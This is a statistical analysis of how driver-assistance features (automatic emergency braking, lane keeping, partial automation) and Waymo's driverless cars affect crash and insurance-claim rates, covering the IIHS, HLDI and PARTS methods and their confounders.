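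Overall insurance losses are a poor measure of harm to people. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) attributes much of Bundle F's benefit to rear automatic emergency braking, which prevents the parking-lot bumps that make up most claims. Mazda's version works at about 2 to 4 mph. The 39% fall in property damage claims therefore doesn't show that injuries fell by 39%. The study's estimate for injuries is a 21% reduction, and that estimate is uncertain.

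### What the regression cannot fix

The regression can't separate the effects of features that always come together. Dividing the rate ratios for Bundles D and C (0.838 / 0.945 = 0.887) suggests that the whole upgrade from C to D prevented another 11% of collision claims. This reduction can't be attributed to pedestrian detection alone, because that feature arrived with a newer version of the whole braking system, which IIHS thinks was probably also better at avoiding other cars.

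It also can't make up for the missing crash types. Including crashes that a feature can't affect makes the percentage effects smaller, but it doesn't make a feature look beneficial when it isn't.

Assuming that unlisted cars were unequipped usually makes a feature look less effective too. If a feature prevents 20% of claims but a tenth of the cars counted as unequipped have it, the estimate falls to about 18%. Drivers who switch a feature off also lower the estimate. The institute has no data on whether a feature was on at the time of a crash, though IIHS surveys suggest that most drivers leave theirs on.

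Confounding by careful buyers is more worrying, because it can exaggerate a benefit. The regression adjusts for age, sex, marital status and location, but not for how cautious people are or how far they drive. Suppose that 20% of people who buy a feature, and 10% of those who don't, belong to an exceptionally careful group with 25% fewer claims. The buyers would then have 2.6% fewer claims even if the feature did nothing, which equals Bundle A's entire estimated effect on collision claims. The same trait could not explain the 39% fall in property damage claims with Bundle F, because the difference would be only 25% even if every buyer were in the careful group and nobody else was.

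Researchers can therefore look for a pattern that careful driving would not produce. Headlights that turn with the steering wheel, for example, should prevent crashes at night but not during the day. An earlier Highway Loss Data Institute study found significantly fewer collision and property damage claims at night for 2010 Mazda 3s with these headlights, and no significant difference during the day. The heads-up display, which projects speed and navigation onto the windshield, has no such check. Cars with it had 3% fewer collision claims and 9% fewer injury liability claims. This may be because drivers look down less, or because the people who pay for the option are safer drivers anyway.

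### Partial automation on BMWs

The partial automation in these studies combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in the centre of its lane. Cars with it generally also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), so comparing them with cars that have neither would credit the lane centring with preventing crashes that AEB prevented. Measuring the effect of lane centring requires a comparison with cars that have all the same features except lane centring.

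HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) came close to making this comparison. It applied the same regression method to about 8 million insured years of BMWs and Minis, each with one of four packages or none. Each figure in the table again compares vehicles that had a package with vehicles that had none of these features.

| BMW package | Property damage claim frequency (95% range) | Injury liability claim frequency (95% range) |
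|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane departure warnings | +2.7% (−4.7 to +10.7) | +6.9% (−12.4 to +30.4) |
| The warnings plus AEB | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6) | −18.9% (−26.3 to −10.8) |
| The above plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0) | −25.9% (−48.8 to +7.1) |
| The above plus lane steering and front cross-traffic alert | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0) | −31.0% (−39.9 to −20.7) |

BMWs with partial automation had 25% fewer property damage claims, but those with everything except the lane steering and the cross-traffic alert had almost the same reduction. Dividing the two rate ratios (0.750 / 0.753) gives 0.996, so those two additions made no measurable difference.

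That evidence is weaker than it sounds because fewer than 1% of the insured years came from cars with adaptive cruise control but no lane steering. If the two estimates are independent, the ratio of 0.996 has a 95% range of about 0.85 to 1.16. The result is therefore consistent with lane steering preventing 15% of the remaining claims or adding 16%.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that BMW's automatic braking was itself better on cars with adaptive cruise control. It worked at all speeds on those cars, but only up to 35 mph on some models without adaptive cruise control. It would therefore also be wrong to credit adaptive cruise control with the improvement from 12.8% to 24.7%. The Mazda bundles, like the BMW packages, probably differed in a way that wasn't clear from their names.

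The institute reached a similar result for the Nissan Rogue, whose partial automation is called ProPILOT Assist. HLDI's first study, of 2017–18 models, used regression to estimate the effects of cruise control and ProPILOT separately, and found that ProPILOT reduced collision claims by only 1%. A 2021 study added the 2019 model year. IIHS reports that AEB with forward collision warning cut property damage claims by 8% in that study, and that neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT added any benefit.

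However, insurance claims are a poor way to measure this benefit, because partial automation is meant for highways and claims don't include the type of road. According to Cicchino, only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstates. If drivers used the system half the time on those roads, even a perfect system could prevent at most 3% of crashes, and automatic emergency braking would have prevented some of those anyway. The system would prevent an even smaller share of insurance claims, because many claims come from parking lots.

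### Checking the roads where the system is rarely on

Cicchino therefore studied the same BMWs and Nissans in police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, with mileage estimated from odometer readings. She could limit the comparison to rear-end and lane departure crashes on highways. AEB with forward collision warning cut the Rogue's rate of hitting the car ahead by 49%. The reduction in all property damage claims was only 8%, because those claims include crashes that the system isn't designed to prevent.

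Rogues with ProPILOT had lower rear-end crash rates than Rogues with AEB alone, but ProPILOT may not be the reason. On highways, their rate was 26% lower (95% range for the rate ratio, 0.55 to 1.00). Cicchino found a larger difference, 43% (0.41 to 0.80), on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation. If ProPILOT had caused the difference, it should have been larger on highways.

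Lane departure crashes followed the same pattern. Rogues with ProPILOT had 25% fewer of these crashes on highways and 31% fewer on slow roads than Rogues with lane departure prevention alone. The highway difference was greatest in the dark, at 43%, which suggested a difference in headlights. Some Rogues of those years had headlights that IIHS rated poor, and IIHS says that those with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. Better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so they could explain only part of the difference. Cicchino doesn't know what explains the rest, though buyers of ProPILOT may also have driven differently.

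The BMW comparison covers only lane departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had better automatic braking, which ruled out a fair comparison of rear-end crashes. Adding partial automation to lane departure prevention gave a rate ratio of 0.89 on highways, with a range of 0.68 to 1.17. The same paper cites a study of General Motors' Super Cruise that also found no meaningful difference on highways.

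Harkey, the IIHS president, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". This is a reasonable warning to buyers, who shouldn't rely on a safety benefit that these studies didn't find. But the BMW range still includes a reduction of almost a third, and the Rogue study had only 69 highway lane departure crashes in cars with ProPILOT. The systems also date from 2013 to 2019, and newer ones may work better.

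All these comparisons group cars by whether they have the system, although many owners hardly use it. Cicchino cites a study in which Super Cruise was never used in 28% of the vehicles that had it. Data from the cars could show when a system was on, but comparing crashes with it on and off would introduce another confounder. Drivers use partial automation less on curved roads, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so the system would look safer than it is unless researchers also matched the roads.

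## Estimating a safety effect when nobody recorded the mileage

Cicchino could compare crash rates on different kinds of road because she had both police crash reports and odometer readings. Researchers often have the police reports but not the mileage. They can then use a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses the number of crashes that a safeguard can't affect in place of mileage.

### Struck cars as a measure of driving

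Automatic emergency braking (AEB) should make a car less likely to run into the vehicle ahead, but it should have little effect on how often other drivers hit the car from behind. That depends on their own braking and on how much time the car spends in traffic. If one group of cars travels twice as far as another on similar roads, its cars will be hit from behind about twice as often. The number of cars struck from behind in each group therefore shows the groups' relative mileage.

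The method compares the number of striking cars with the number of struck cars in each group:

effectiveness = 1 − (striking / struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking / struck, without AEB)

Here it is with invented counts.

| | Striking cars | Struck cars | Striking ÷ struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 200 | 500 | 0.40 |
| Without AEB | 800 | 1,000 | 0.80 |

The effectiveness is 1 − 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%. The struck cars indicate that the AEB group did half as much driving as the other group, so without AEB it would have had about 400 striking crashes instead of 200. Comparing only the striking cars, 200 against 800, would overstate the reduction as 75% because it ignores the difference in driving.

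We can estimate the effect of automatic emergency braking (AEB) without knowing the mileage. Suppose cars with AEB travel m miles and cars without it travel n miles. Other drivers hit both groups from behind r times per mile. Cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead s times per mile, and AEB reduces that rate by a fraction E. The ratio of crashes into the vehicle ahead to crashes from behind is ms(1 − E) / mr for cars with AEB and ns / nr for cars without it. The mileage cancels within each ratio, and dividing the first ratio by the second leaves 1 − E. The value of r also cancels, as long as it is the same for both groups.

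This is the same calculation as the reporting odds ratio for drug side effects. However, crashes in which the car was struck increase with driving, whereas reports of other side effects have no fixed relation to the number of patients. Evans used dry-road crashes in a similar way in a study of antilock brakes.

With these counts, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/500 + 1/800 + 1/1,000), or about 0.096. The 95% range for effectiveness is roughly 40% to 59%. All four counts add to the uncertainty, so having too few struck cars can limit a study as much as having too few striking cars.

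### What the carmakers' pooled data show

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) has applied the method to most of the American car market. NHTSA and several manufacturers set it up in 2018. MITRE, a not-for-profit, runs it and analyses the data under the partners' direction, so the manufacturers help direct research on their own products. They also require at least three manufacturers in each class of vehicle to protect their anonymity, so nobody outside can tell whose automatic emergency braking works best.

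PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) uses data from nine manufacturers on the factory equipment of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched the vehicles' identification numbers to police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had crashed. The calculation excludes vehicles that never crashed.

In this study, a striking car is one whose front hit the rear of another vehicle in a two-vehicle crash. A struck car is one that another vehicle hit from behind. Both categories exclude parked and reversing cars, which is sensible because other drivers can hit a parked car no matter how little its owner drives.

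MITRE then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of one outcome rather than another. In this case it estimates the odds that a car in the data was striking rather than struck:

log(odds of striking) = b₀ + b₁ × AEB + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

AEB is 1 if the car has factory-fitted automatic emergency braking and 0 if not. exp(b₁) is the ratio from the simple formula, adjusted for factors including the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, speed limit, state, type of vehicle and model year. Police record the weather and light for both striking and struck cars, but an odometer doesn't show how many miles a car travelled in the rain.

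The table gives the estimated effectiveness of each feature against its target crash, with 95% ranges. Every row uses the same struck cars to measure the amount of driving.

| Feature and target crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB: hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB: hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
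| Lane departure warning alone: running off the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane departure prevention: running off the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, prevention and lane centring: running off the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

Every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning, so the first row shows their combined effect. The pedestrian row leaves out crashes without a reported injury because they rarely reach police files. Over 90% of the pedestrian crashes in the data involved an injury.

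### How much depends on the adjustment

The ranges in the table allow for chance but not for differences between the groups that the regression did not adjust for. One way to judge that risk is to compare the estimates with and without the adjustment. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier study of the same vehicles, includes the counts needed for the simple formula. For AEB, these are 115,248 striking and 364,432 struck cars with the feature, and 467,649 striking and 618,350 struck cars without it.

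| Feature | Simple formula | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | 58% | 49% |
| Pedestrian AEB | 26% | 9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | 8% | 2% |
| Warning and lane departure prevention | 32% | 5% |
| Warning, prevention and lane centring | 40% | 4% |

The estimate for automatic emergency braking (AEB) is fairly secure, because adjusting for more than a dozen factors changed it by only nine percentage points. For the most advanced lane features, the adjustment removed nine-tenths of the apparent benefit, leaving 4%. A small remaining difference between the groups could account for that 4%, or could make the benefit look smaller than it is.

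This method is hard to apply to lane features because cars run off the road in different places from where they get hit from behind. PARTS notes that road departures are more common in rural areas with high speed limits. If cars without lane features do more of their driving on empty country roads, other drivers will hit them from behind less often. The method will then underestimate how far they travelled and make their road departures look too frequent. The regression adjusts for the speed limit, but not for traffic or whether the road had visible lane markings.

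The earlier study also compared AEB's record on the road with its results in NHTSA's track tests. In one test, a car travelling at 45 mph approaches another moving at 20 mph and must brake without the driver's help. AEB was less effective on the road in models that failed this test than in cars with AEB overall. The track result was therefore somewhat useful as a surrogate measure, unlike the stopping distances of antilock brakes. It was still an imperfect guide, because models with no test results did better than the overall average. PARTS advises caution about that group, since results could be missing for several reasons.

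### Injuries, and crashes that AEB softens

AEB appears to prevent a larger share of injury crashes than of crashes in general, but a smaller share of the worst ones. Police officers, not doctors, grade the injuries, and nearly 90% of the crashes graded "moderate or worse" involved nothing worse than what the officer recorded as a suspected minor injury. In those crashes alone, the reduction was 57.0% (95% range, 55.4% to 58.5%). The 55.3% figure therefore mostly describes AEB's effect on minor injuries, and 41.8% is the better guide to its effect on serious ones. PARTS suggests that serious crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB isn't designed to handle.

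PARTS divided the striking crashes by injury but compared each group with the same set of struck crashes, whatever their severity. The struck crashes serve only to estimate how much the cars were driven, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt. Limiting them to injury crashes could bias the estimate. Cars with AEB might, for example, be newer and protect their occupants better, so that 20% fewer of the crashes in which they are struck cause an injury. The calculation would then underestimate their driving by 20%, and a true effectiveness of 50% would appear as 37.5% (1 − 0.5 / 0.8).

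The estimates also can't separate crashes that AEB prevented from crashes that it softened. Suppose cars without AEB would have had 100 injury crashes and the same cars with it have 45. AEB may have prevented the other 55, or all 55 may have happened at a lower speed and hurt nobody. The effectiveness is 55% either way. The 49.1% figure for all crashes has the same ambiguity, because some softened crashes will have been too minor for anyone to call the police. The difference hardly matters to someone counting injured people, but an insurer still has to pay for repairs after a softened crash.

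### When almost every new car has the feature

The comparison requires cars without the feature, and these are becoming rare. PARTS reported in 2024 that the most common driver assistance features had reached 91% to 94% of the market. About half of the 2019 model-year cars in the crash data lacked AEB, but too few cars from later model years lacked it for a reliable comparison. Those that remain may also be unusual, such as basic models that companies buy for their fleets.

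Comparing new cars that have AEB with older cars that lack it would exaggerate the benefit, because newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons. PARTS therefore estimated how the odds of striking changed from one model year to the next among 2015–19 cars without AEB. It assumed that the trend continued in a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and subtracted it from the results for cars from 2020 onwards:

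corrected coefficient = coefficient − trend × (model year − 2019)

In an invented example, 2023 cars with AEB have a coefficient of −0.80 compared with 2019 cars without it, which would mean an effectiveness of 55%. If the trend is −0.02 a year, it accounts for −0.08 of that over four years, so the corrected coefficient is −0.72 and the effectiveness is 51%. But if the trend stopped in 2019, the effectiveness is 55%, and if it doubled to −0.04 a year, the effectiveness is 47%. Checking which is true would require data on post-2019 cars without AEB, and those cars are missing.

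The evidence that AEB is getting better depends on this assumption. The results section of the November study gives an effectiveness of 45.5% for 2015–17 models and 51.6% for 2021–23 models. Its summary gives 44% and 53%, without explaining the difference. The first pair is more believable because the earlier study found 46% and 52%. PARTS calls the improvement statistically significant, but that test accounts only for chance. In the invented example, a modest error in the trend changed the answer by four points, so an error of that size could account for much of the six-point improvement.

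For crashes with moderate or worse injury, the estimate rose from 49.1% to 58.5%. The announcement of the study, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, gave 58.5% as "up to 60%". The study's results section reports that the rise was not statistically significant, but its discussion section calls it significant.

PARTS has called for new methods that don't need a group of unequipped cars. Until someone develops one, the best time to measure a safeguard is while many people still don't have it.

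### Testing the main assumption

Everything so far assumes that AEB doesn't change how often other drivers hit the equipped car from behind. But it could, because a car that brakes hard, whether for a real hazard or a shadow, gives the driver behind less time to react.

Suppose that AEB made the cars in the first example 10% more likely to be struck, so that 550 were struck instead of 500. The formula would give 1 − (200/550) / (800/1,000), or 55%, instead of the true 50%, because it would count the 50 extra crashes AEB caused as extra driving. A system with the same side effect and no benefit would appear to be 9% effective.

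Antilock brakes show how large this error could be. Evans estimated that, on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes had 32% fewer crashes into the car ahead but were struck from behind 30% more often. Quasi-induced exposure would have combined these estimates into an effectiveness of 48% (1 − 0.68 / 1.30), without revealing the increase in crashes from behind.

The only way to check a quasi-induced exposure estimate is to measure driving separately. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) did this for 8.6 million vehicles, using odometer readings that dealers took during servicing or that the cars transmitted. Each of the nine manufacturers supplied readings for one small SUV and one pickup truck. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced striking crashes by an estimated 50% (95% range, 47% to 53%) using mileage, and by 48%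 (44% to 51%) using quasi-induced exposure on the same crashes with the same adjustments.

PARTS also used the mileage to calculate how often other drivers hit each group from behind. They hit cars with AEB 6% less often per mile (1% to 10%), the opposite of what the hard-braking theory predicts. When PARTS analysed vehicles individually instead of in groups, the range widened to between 3% more often and 14% less often, so there may be no difference. If the 6% is real, quasi-induced exposure slightly underestimates AEB's benefit, and correcting for it raises the estimate from 48% to about 51% (1 − 0.52 × 0.94).

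It isn't clear why automatic emergency braking would protect a car from being hit from behind. Perhaps the warning makes drivers brake earlier and more gently. Owners of cars with and without the system may also differ in age or sex, which PARTS couldn't check because it had no such information on the people who drove the miles.

*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), an older study, used a third measure of exposure. It compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year for models on which the systems were optional. The updated results, reported in IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), were a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes and a 56% reduction in those that caused injuries. Both are within one percentage point of the PARTS estimates, although the study covered crashes from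 2010 to 2014 and involved earlier systems.

This agreement is good evidence that struck cars are an adequate substitute for mileage for AEB. It doesn't rule out confounding by careful drivers, which would affect all three methods, because careful drivers may be hit from behind about as often as anyone else. But to explain the whole result, careful driving would have to halve the rate at which drivers hit the car in front, which isn't plausible after adjusting for age, sex and alcohol.

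The mileage check was much less useful for lane features. It estimated that they reduced road departures by 13%, with a range from a 25% increase to a 40% reduction. Quasi-induced exposure gave a 15% reduction (3% to 26%) for the same vehicles. The two estimates are close, but the mileage-based range is so wide that it does little to confirm the other estimate.

PARTS also tried to analyse fatal crashes, but there were too few for the regression to give stable results. It cites earlier research suggesting that the method's assumptions may not hold for these crashes. One likely reason is that struck cars represent ordinary driving in traffic, while fatal crashes involve more speeding and drinking. Two groups of cars could be struck equally often even if their owners differ in how often they speed or drive drunk. Limiting the struck cars to those in fatal crashes wouldn't help, because whether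 the occupants survive depends on how well the car protects them. PARTS plans to use a national file of fatal crashes with a different measure of exposure.

### Fitted or switched on

The manufacturers' records list the features each car had when it left the factory, but not whether the driver had turned a feature off or whether it was working at the time of the crash. Every PARTS estimate is therefore for cars fitted with a feature, including those in which it was off.

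If drivers who turn a feature off have about the same risk as those who leave it on, the two kinds of effect are related simply:

effectiveness when fitted = share of driving with the feature on × effectiveness when on

A lane feature that is on for half of all driving and prevents 10% of road departures while on would have a fitted effectiveness of 5%, close to what PARTS found. A feature that prevents 20% but annoys drivers into using it for only a quarter of their driving would also have a fitted effectiveness of 5%. Engineers therefore can't tell from the estimate whether to improve the steering or make the alerts less irritating. PARTS cites research showing that drivers use lane keeping less than the other features it studied, so low use is probably part of the reason the effect was small.

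The fitted estimate is still the right one for a regulator deciding whether to require a feature, because some drivers will turn it off even if manufacturers have to install it. The estimate is probably too low for a buyer who plans to keep the feature on.

PARTS proposes to use data that cars transmit to measure how many miles people drive with each feature switched on. That would show how much low use reduces the benefit, but comparing crashes with a feature on and off would be confounded by road type, as it is for partial automation.

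## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Every car in a robotaxi fleet drives itself, so researchers can't compare similar cars with and without the technology, as PARTS could for automatic emergency braking. They have to compare the fleet with human drivers, whose cars, routes and crash records all differ from the fleet's. Researchers have built benchmarks for human drivers from insurance claims and from police reports.

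### Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles

Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), and Waymo compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with a benchmark for human drivers (Di Lillo et al., 2024). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over that distance. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Waymo therefore had 88% fewer property damage claims (1 − 9/78) and 92% fewer bodily injury claims (1 − 2/26).

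An insurer knows where a driver lives, but usually not where the car goes. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore calibrated the human claims by residential postcode to match the areas where Waymo drove. This works well if most crashes happen near the driver's home. But a suburban commuter who hits a parked van downtown adds a claim to the suburb's rate, and a city resident who spends the week on freeways adds freeway miles, which Waymo's cars weren't driving. Insurers also record exposure in insured years, so a benchmark per mile depends on an estimate of how far people drive.

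Injury claims take time to be filed and resolved, so the most recent miles look safer than they will turn out to be unless the analyst allows for late claims against both driverless cars and human drivers. Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open at the time of the count, so the final number could be lower than two if either closed without a payment, or higher if other people filed claims.

Employees of Swiss Re and Waymo wrote the study. Waymo has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't easily check it because the insurance claims for human drivers aren't public. According to Waymo's safety page, which has data up to June 2026, the study is still under peer review.

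Waymo's cars are new, while many human drivers have old cars without automatic braking, so the study included a second benchmark limited to cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These had fewer claims than the average car, but Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Those percentages imply that at the benchmark's rates, Waymo would have had about 64 property damage claims and 20 injury claims, so newer cars account for only a small part of the difference.

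Insurance claims can't establish who was responsible for a collision, although Waymo (2024) said the study showed it had "no responsibility in the vast majority of the collisions" involving its cars. A company with video of every crash can resist a weak claim more easily than an ordinary driver, and a rich company may attract claims that nobody would bother to make against an individual. Waymo's safety page describes fault as a legal determination and gives no fault information for the company's crashes.

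### What two claims can prove

Two is a very small number on which to base a 92% reduction. The logarithm formula used for earlier examples is unreliable with so few events, but an exact range can be calculated from the Poisson distribution. The upper limit is the average number of claims, λ, at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 7.2

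The lower limit is the average at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.24

Two observed claims are therefore compatible with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 claims over the same distance. Dividing these limits by the 26 expected claims gives rate ratios of 0.009 and 0.28, or a reduction of 72% to 99%. The table applies the same method to both kinds of claim and both benchmarks.

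| Claims and benchmark | Waymo claims (95% range) | Expected claims | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage, all cars | 9 (4.1 to 17.1) | 78 | 88% (78% to 95%) |
| Bodily injury, all cars | 2 (0.24 to 7.2) | 26 | 92% (72% to 99%) |
| Property damage, newer cars | 9 (4.1 to 17.1) | about 64 | 86% (73% to 94%) |
| Bodily injury, newer cars | 2 (0.24 to 7.2) | about 20 | 90% (64% to 99%) |

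The calculation treats the benchmark as a fixed number, which is reasonable as far as chance is concerned because human drivers have so many more claims. Waymo illustrates this with its 34 air bag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human group has more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly changes the uncertainty range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 34 crashes.

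The ranges leave out any error in the benchmark, such as the wrong mix of neighbourhoods. That error would have to be very large to explain the result, because two injury claims would be compatible with no benefit only if the true expected number were about 7 instead of 26. Late claims would affect the result less. A third injury claim would put the reduction between 66% and 98%. If both open claims were dropped, the reduction would be at least 86%.

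An earlier study by the same group found no injury claims over 3.8 million miles, and Waymo's safety page still describes such claims as "completely eliminated". At the later study's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 3.9 injury claims over that distance. When no claims are observed, the exact upper confidence limit on the expected number is 3.7, so the result was compatible with a reduction of as little as 5%.

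### Police-reportable crashes in four cities

In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order and removed everything that would not normally appear in a police file.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
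| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

Many of the original reports were updates or duplicates. Some duplicates arose because General Motors owned the robotaxi company Cruise, and both had to report each Cruise crash. Some reports described incidents that were not real crashes, such as cars running over small debris and a parking gate coming down on a car.

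The three researchers then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the side of the car. Two of the three had to agree on a classification, and they discussed the crashes on which no two agreed. They classed 80 of the 736 crashes as reportable and 79 as "maybe", and the 22% includes both groups.

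Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so their 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% range 0.25 to 0.40). The human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time.

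The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. They excluded 308 of the 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. If they had kept all 372, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. If they had kept only the 25 they were confident about, it would have been 88% lower than the human rate. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate at about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have to be wrong about roughly 139 of the crashes they excluded.

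Wrongly excluded crashes seem unlikely to explain Waymo's lower rate. Teoh and colleagues checked their classification by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs for 68% of the crashes they had classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of those they had excluded. If 16% of the 308 excluded Waymo crashes belonged in the count, the total would be about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

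The institute has no obvious stake in Waymo's success, but its study isn't fully independent because Waymo supplied the figure of 50 million miles. If the true distance were 10% shorter, the reduction would be 65% instead of 68%, so only a very large error in the mileage would change the conclusion.

The reduction was larger for injury crashes than for crashes in general. Waymo's driverless cars had 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 per million miles for human drivers, a reduction of 81% (range 68% to 89%). Injury information was missing from the reports of another seven Waymo crashes. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction would be 72%.

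Part of this reduction comes from driverless cars travelling empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, the reduction would be about 66% instead of 75%, counting crashes with unknown injuries as injury crashes in both groups. Putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit per mile, but it doesn't mean the car drives better. Teoh and colleagues point out that this benefit could also disappear if robotaxis added enough traffic to the roads.

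### Why the cities differ

Waymo's advantage appears to vary greatly from city to city. The ranges in the table come from exact Poisson limits on Waymo's crash counts.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% (−84% to −66%) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% (−58% to −4%) |
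| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% (−89% to −37%) |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% (−87% to +270%) |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure, because Waymo had driven only about half a million miles there. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is too large to dismiss as chance, but much of it probably comes from differences in the records of human crashes. More than half of the human crashes in the San Francisco records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona required drivers to report crashes with damage above $300, while California's threshold was $1,000, so the Phoenix records should include more minor crashes and make human drivers there look worse.

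Injury crashes are less sensitive to such rules, and Waymo's reduction in these crashes looks similar across the cities. Its rate was 81% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 76% lower in San Francisco and 77% lower in Los Angeles. These figures come from only seven, five and two Waymo crashes respectively, so the true reductions could still differ between cities.

The comparison also can't adjust for differences between roads within a city. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit or time of day for these cities, so the researchers couldn't tell how much these conditions favoured Waymo or the human drivers.

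### Waymo's own figures

Researchers at Waymo have published similar comparisons. Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles in a 2024 paper and 56.7 million in a 2025 paper, both peer-reviewed. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the second paper found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers.

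Waymo now updates the figures on its safety page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The approximate counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided given on that page.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
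| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

Based on three crashes, the exact range for the reduction in serious injuries is 85% to 99%. The air bag figure helps check whether empty cars explain the reduction in injuries, because Waymo says its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction is the same for air bag deployments as for injuries, so empty seats can't be the main explanation.

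The human benchmark for injury crashes is adjusted upward to include the estimated 32% that are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ in the cities where Waymo operates.

Geography affects the comparison more. Waymo weights human crash rates by how much its own cars drive in each part of a city, which gives an injury benchmark for San Francisco of 6.71 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.27 for the wider urban area, or about 1.9 after the same allowance for unreported crashes. With that allowance, the two benchmarks are almost identical for Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the weighting is a likely cause of the gap in San Francisco, where downtown streets are much busier than the suburbs.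 Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the adjusted figure for the wider area. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for cars that work mainly in the centre, but the estimated reduction depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

Police files list only vehicles that hit something or were hit. To count robotaxis and human drivers the same way, Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo's total does not include the crash.

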